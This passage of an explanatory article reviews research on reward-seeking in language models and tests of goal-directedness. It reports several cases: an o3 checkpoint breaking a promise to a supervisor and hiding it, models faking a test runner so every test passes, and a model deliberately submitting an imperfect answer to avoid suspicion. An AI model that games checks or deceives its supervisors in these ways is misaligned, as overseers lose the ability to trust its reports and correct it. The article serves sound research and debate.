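Going from 50% to 60% counts as 0.4 and going from 89% to 99% counts as 2.5.

The other parties were users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow it. The researchers also compared these three with one another, because those gaps would have grown as well if training had simply made the model more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. They repeated the comparisons for two other style choices, quotation marks and error handling, and gave each party the same number of documents and nearly the same number of tokens.

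To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and note that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. The method may therefore be better at detecting changes in a model's loyalties than at measuring them in absolute terms.

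### The grader gap over o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in o3's capabilities training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was set against. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others, such as coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, where the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

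A further experiment used invented documents about honesty. For one copy of each checkpoint, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. The test was a programming task that the model could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary access, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model made the promise and broke it.

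| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before anyone fine-tuned it on the documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task barely changed this, but believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, probably because they brought honesty to mind. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one on Log Falsification.

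In one run that the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's demand for honesty. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it stopped there. It promised not to use the tool, then used it and didn't tell the user.

The researchers considered several other explanations for the growing gap. The most serious is that later checkpoints mentioned the invented facts more often in their reasoning. When the researchers kept only the runs in which the model correctly recalled a preference, the average gap still grew. But very few of the early checkpoint's runs met this condition (at most 1.1% on each of ten sets of tasks), so the check is weaker than it sounds. They also ruled out longer reasoning as the cause. They did not test whether "grader" is simply more closely associated with coding than "user" or "leadership" is, but they suggest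 doing so by setting the grader against Python's official style guide.

In many of the coding runs, o3 may have remembered only the grader's preferences, rather than weighing them against its developers' and siding with the grader. On the four sets of tasks where the researchers counted, the checkpoints' written reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, and almost never mentioned those of users or the leadership. Acting on the grader's preferences alone would still count as reward-seeking, since the behaviour depends on a belief about the grader, but it would be a milder failing than knowingly defying the developers. The run with the broken promise is better evidence that o3 made a deliberate choice.

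### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained to cheat on coding tasks, one based on gpt-oss-120b and one on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for list comprehensions rose after this training from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents didn't mention any of the cheats the models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues think the training taught a broad tendency to satisfy the grader as well as particular tricks.

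Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, took a different view of what such training teaches. They trained the same two base models to cheat, and Højmark's team may have tested the resulting models. Their gpt-oss-120b often wrote something like "let's cheat" before it started. On some tasks it replaced the program that runs commands with a fake one that always reported success, so every test passed.

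Both models also cheated more on tasks they hadn't trained on, but they often tried the first exploit they came up with and then gave up. In a maze task, the file that computed the reward had a flaw they could exploit. They did so the few times they found the file, but they seldom looked for it. A model with a strong general drive for reward would presumably have searched harder. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a slight inclination to use them, though they say longer or better training might have produced something more consistent.

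The two findings are compatible, because a model could readily comply with preferences it knows about and make little effort to discover others. Højmark's method gives the model the grader's preference and measures whether it complies by writing a loop instead of a comprehension. In the maze, the model had to work out what the grader rewarded and then how to exploit it.

### How far the o3 result reaches

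All four o3 checkpoints came from one training run, and none had received safety training. The result therefore reflects what capabilities training did to o3 partway through, and the released model may have behaved differently. Most of the tasks were also short. The documents were false and sometimes implausible, as when they attributed a policy on quotation marks to OpenAI's leadership, and the researchers doubt that future models will always accept such beliefs without noticing the intervention. Fine-tuning could also have changed the models in ways that nobody measured.

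The method also cannot distinguish wanting reward as an end from wanting it as a means. One model might break its promise because it values the grader's approval for its own sake, and another because it expects approval to protect its goals from further changes. Both would have the same grader gap, but they would behave differently once the grader no longer had influence over them, which is the situation that worries the researchers most.

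Evidence from other models supports the o3 result. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 represents highly exploitable tasks differently from less exploitable ones, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked.

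The o3 result supports Paul Christiano's argument against Turner on the direction of change, but it doesn't show how far the change would go with more training.

### Turner's revised view and his two predictions

Turner replies that the cheating people have seen in language models is almost entirely specification gaming, whereas his 2022 essay was about agents that pursue the reward signal itself. He blames the confusion on the term "reward hacking", which has covered both since a well-known 2016 paper. He admits that he nearly made the same mistake, and had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed.

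He withdraws one of his arguments. In 2022 he argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent wouldn't know about reward that early. He was picturing a robot that learns from scratch. A language model has read about reward and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about getting reward from the start, and training can reinforce those thoughts.

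Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. Language models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs always chase reward, and may act out that stereotype. He also thinks developers could easily make a model prioritise reward if they wanted to, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimiser unless someone intends it, and he has published the conditions under which he would consider himself wrong.

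To refute his main prediction, a published result would have to show a system that, given a clear choice between getting more reward and doing the task, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal, for instance by altering the reward function or stored scores, or by deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

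The July 2026 result on o3 comes closest to showing where the behaviour originates. The grader gap grew during ordinary capabilities training, and the invented documents neither told the model to maximise reward nor showed it how. A strict reader might still object that the researchers measured the model only after further fine-tuning.

The result does not meet the requirement about choices. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs where doing so both finished the task and earned the reward, so the two didn't conflict. The condition where the grader rewarded honesty is closer to what Turner asks for, because a model that kept its promise couldn't finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise in only 9% of those runs, but an honest model would also have kept its promise, and the documents had drawn attention to honesty. In separate tests designed to elicit reward-seeking,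 the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs, well short of 70%.

The clearest gap in the result is that it doesn't show a model influencing the reward signal. Using the quotation marks that a grader prefers earns reward but doesn't affect the grader. When the late checkpoint broke its promise, the supervisor it deceived didn't assign the reward. Højmark's team cites a closer example from another company, Anthropic, which reported that Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. That looks like an attempt to deceive whoever was checking, but one incident can't show how often this happens.

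Turner's prediction still stands, but the conditions for refuting it are stricter than his definition of a reward optimiser, which only requires choosing reward over the task. The network that follows a rigged reward signal instead of the coins from a slot machine arguably meets that definition, but it doesn't try to influence the signal. Similarly, a language model's beliefs about graders could determine nearly everything it does without refuting the prediction.

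His other prediction is about the cause. Refuting it would require first refuting the main prediction, then showing that the behaviour didn't depend on what the model had read about AI. Researchers could show this by repeating the result with a model whose training text contained nothing about AI, by reliably removing the stereotype of the misbehaving AI and finding that the behaviour persisted, or by credibly tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone. The o3 experiments weren't designed to settle this. Their comparison of early and late checkpoints shows that the grader gap grew during reinforcement learning, but o3 had presumably read a great deal about AI and reward before that training began.

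## Tests of whether a high-level description fits

Turner's conditions would test one high-level description, that a system is a reward optimiser. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed more general tests, which could apply to any claim that a network "plans" or "pursues" something. Some require only that the description predict behaviour, while stricter ones also require that the parts of the description match parts of the network.

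### Prediction and the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in describing a system as having goals and beliefs when this helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move by working through all its calculations, but that would take far too long. They can instead assume that the program wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will play a good move.

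The usual objection is that if successful prediction is enough to show that a system has a goal, then a thermostat has one, because the intentional stance works on it too. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. We could predict this by saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the heating will help.

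One reply is to compare the goal description with a simpler one. "The switch closes when the sensor is below 20 degrees" predicts everything that the goal description does in ordinary use, and it does better in unusual cases, such as when someone holds a candle under the sensor and the heating stays off while the room freezes. For a good chess program, nobody has a comparably short description of the mechanism that predicts its moves in new positions.

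Researchers can use probabilities to compare descriptions of a system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) describes earlier work by Orseau and others that calculates how likely it is that an observed system is an agent with a goal or "just a device". Suppose a mouse reaches a junction ten times, with cheese always on the left, and turns left every time. We could describe it as going towards cheese 90% of the time or as turning left 90% of the time. Both descriptions give these ten turns a probability of 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, so the observations don't favour either.

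Now suppose the cheese was on the right in five of the ten trials and the mouse went to it every time. Under the cheese description, the turns still have a probability of 0.35, but under the left-turning description they have a probability of 0.9<sup>5</sup> × 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.000006. The evidence therefore favours the cheese description by 59,049 to 1. An observer who had initially thought a simple habit 100 times more likely than a goal would now strongly favour the goal.

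More trials with the cheese on the left would never have settled the question. In CoinRun, too, the researchers had to move the coin.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. The experimenter chooses a set of decisions to study and a candidate goal, written as a utility function *U* that assigns a number to each outcome, and then works out how an agent with that goal would behave.

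An agent might pursue a goal skilfully or clumsily, so the method considers every level of success. For each level, it takes the most random policy that achieves that much utility on average, which avoids unnecessary assumptions about the agent. For a single decision, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,E[U\mid d',s]}}$$

where *s* is the situation, *d* is an action and β controls how strongly the policy favours actions with high utility. At β = 0 the policy is random, and at very large β it nearly always picks the best action. The score measures how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's actual behaviour π than a random guess among *n* actions does:

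$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\; E_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\ln\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

In an example from the paper, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln ½, or −0.69, for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

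A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, which lets the goal predict its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The thermostat objection still applies to this measure, which compares the candidate goal with random guessing rather than with a simpler description of the mechanism. A thermostat that always switches correctly would therefore get the maximum score for the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees.

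The score also depends on which goals the experimenter considers. If the candidates include utility functions over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one of those functions rewards exactly what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the experimenter leaves out the outcome the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low.

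A computer search for the utility function that best predicts an agent's behaviour may not find the one the designers used. MacDermott and colleagues tried such a search in a small grid game where the agent has to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. They gradually enlarged the region and used the optimal policy for each size. As the region grew, more policies could reach it, so reaching it became weaker evidence of pursuing it and the score for the true reward fell. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The policies headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true reward did.

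Two goals can be hard to tell apart even when the experimenter has thought of both. MacDermott and colleagues consider a system that can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one. They prove that it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one, provided the experimenter allows every utility function over each. For example, if a model could protect its goals from further training only by getting a good mark from its grader, it would look at least as directed towards the mark as towards protecting its goals. The o3 experiments had the same limitation.

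Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that several such interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

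Experiments can separate many of these goals. If the mouse is just as keen on bread, "it wants cheese" was too narrow. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, so the argument is a good reason not to claim that a system has one exact goal. It is a weaker objection to comparing two stated goals in a situation where they lead to different behaviour, and that comparison is often all a user needs. Someone relying on a CoinRun network needs to know whether it will go for the coin, and can usually ignore whether it would also go for a yellow button.

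Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can read goals from a network's weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But the weights determine what a network does, so anyone could probably have identified the task by running the network on examples of both. The result suggests that the weights contained the information in a form the classifier couldn't use.

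### Copying activations from one run to another

Two descriptions can predict the same outputs but differ on how a network produces them. Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It might add *a* and *b* first and then add *c*, or it might start with *b* and *c*. Both methods give the right total, so we can't find out which one the network uses by checking totals.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to test whether a high-level description fits a network. The researcher writes the description as a small program with named variables and guesses which of the network's activations hold each variable. The researcher then changes a variable in the program and makes the matching change to the activations. If the program and the network give the same output after every such change, the program is a causal abstraction of the network,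 a simplified description that is still correct about what affects what.

To test the claim that the network computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*, the researcher runs it on 1, 2, 4 and records the activations that supposedly hold *a* + *b*. Next, the researcher runs it on 5, 5, 1 and replaces those activations with the recorded ones. The untouched network would output 11. If the claim is right, the value of *a* + *b* is now 3 instead of 10, so the output should be 3 + 1 = 4. Other possibilities lead to other outputs:

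| What the copied activations hold | Output after copying |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Only *a* | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 |
| Only *b* | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 |
| *b* + *c* | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| The total of all three | 7 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 11 |

Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs, because a single output of 7 or 11 fits two of these possibilities. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so they often test a random sample.

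Like the interventions on the Sokoban and rhyming networks, this test is stricter than a probe. Geiger and colleagues applied it to two models that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in examples full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A model based on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, got 88% right, and a simpler network got 46%. The BERT model partly matched a program that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase, while the simpler network didn't match it at all.

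A network can give the right answer for every input and still fail the test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tiny network that computes "and". It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its first unit computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second. Its second unit computes 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1, which gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs.

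Under the proposed description, the first unit holds the first input and the second unit holds the second. To test this, we can run the network on (0, 1) but replace the first unit's value with its value from a run on (1, 0). According to the description, both inputs are now 1, so the output should be "true". But the units add up to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, which is below the threshold of 1, so the network outputs "false". Each unit's value also depends slightly on the other input, and sometimes the sum passes 1 only with that contribution. Of the 32 possible copies, 26 give the output that the description predicts. This share, 81.25%, is the network's interchange intervention accuracy.

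*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) says an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match. The description of the "and" network gives the same outputs as the network, but its intermediate steps match only approximately.

The same approach could test whether a network pursues a goal. A researcher would look for activations that represent the target, replace them with those for a different target, and check whether the network pursues the new target in many situations. The o3 experiments did something similar without locating any activations, by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader.

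### When the mapping does the work

To copy a variable, researchers need a mapping between the network's activations and the variables in their description. In the "and" network, they could assign one unit to each variable. Larger networks usually spread a variable over many units, so researchers train a mapping to find it. The more complex they allow the mapping to be, the more easily it can make a wrong description appear to fit the network.

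Philosophers have long had a similar problem in deciding whether a physical system runs a program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes early theories on which a system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states in a way that preserves the steps between them. If any such mapping counts, a wall clock can run a chess program, because someone can label one minute as the first state of a particular game, the next minute as the second, and so on. One way to exclude the clock is to require that the system also match what the program would have done in other games. If the opponent had played differently, the program would have responded to the new move, but the clock would have carried on as before. Causal abstraction makes this kind of requirement precise.

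*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the requirement is still too weak if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of any network that does the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer and that, for every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations produces that output. The others are that the network does the task, that its units can be matched to the algorithm's steps in order, and that the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.

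For example, suppose the adding network really adds *b* and *c* first, and a researcher wants to show that it adds *a* and *b* first. The network's activations differ for every input, so a complex enough mapping can recover the inputs 5, 5 and 1 from them and calculate that *a* + *b* is 10. When the researcher replaces this 10 with a 3, the mapping converts the change back into whatever activations make the rest of the network output 4. The network therefore passes the test even though the mapping, rather than the network, added *a* and *b*.

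Sutter and colleagues found that they could train such mappings in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then uses this to choose the right one. With a complex mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Linear mappings, which just take weighted sums of activations, came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model.

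The complex mappings had partly memorised the names. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. They recommend linear mappings when researchers have reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade the mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

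Linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one unit to a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The new unit records whether the subject is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose its value is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and another unit controls the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive values producing "are".

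A linear mapping can treat an equal mixture of these two units as a single variable. Copying this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both units by 3. If the verb unit was at −1, it is now at 2, and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". Someone who saw only this experiment might conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

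The mistake would be easy to discover in this example, because the untouched model writes "is" whether the subject is a man or a woman, and changing the gender unit alone has no effect. The two directions are harder to separate in real models. Sutter and colleagues found misleading variables like this in experiments on grammatical agreement and on adding two-digit numbers. They conclude that a description has to pass the copying test to be faithful to the network, but that passing doesn't guarantee it is faithful.

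Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the best way to judge whether a high-level description fits is through generalisation and prediction. A mapping between the description and the network is better evidence if it works on new names than if it works only on the names used to train it. Researchers can also try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network. If it works equally well there, its success doesn't show that the trained network has learned the algorithm.

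### What common inferences need

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) discusses the argument that language models must be blind to meaning because they are trained to predict missing words. Grindrod replies that the word representations this training produces have also given the best results on many other tasks involving meaning, such as translation and working out which sense of a word a writer intended. A sceptic could still deny that doing well on these tasks requires a grasp of meaning, but pointing to the training method alone would be the redescription fallacy.

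The table lists what this and other common inferences need.

| Inference | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Trained by X, so cannot Y" | A reason why training by X can't produce a network that does Y, or won't in the case at hand | On star graphs, standard next-token training gives too little signal for learning the first move |
| "Trained on X, so wants X" | Tests in which pursuing X leads to different behaviour from pursuing things that accompanied X in training | When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the networks generally ignored it |
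| "Goal X predicts its behaviour, so it pursues X" | Better predictions than simpler descriptions and rival goals give, in situations where they differ | A mouse that follows the cheese to either side passes, and a thermostat doesn't |
| "Does Y under intervention, so represents Y" | A mapping too simple to compute Y itself, success on new inputs, and evidence that the network uses the same information in ordinary runs | A complex mapping "found" an algorithm in language models with random weights |
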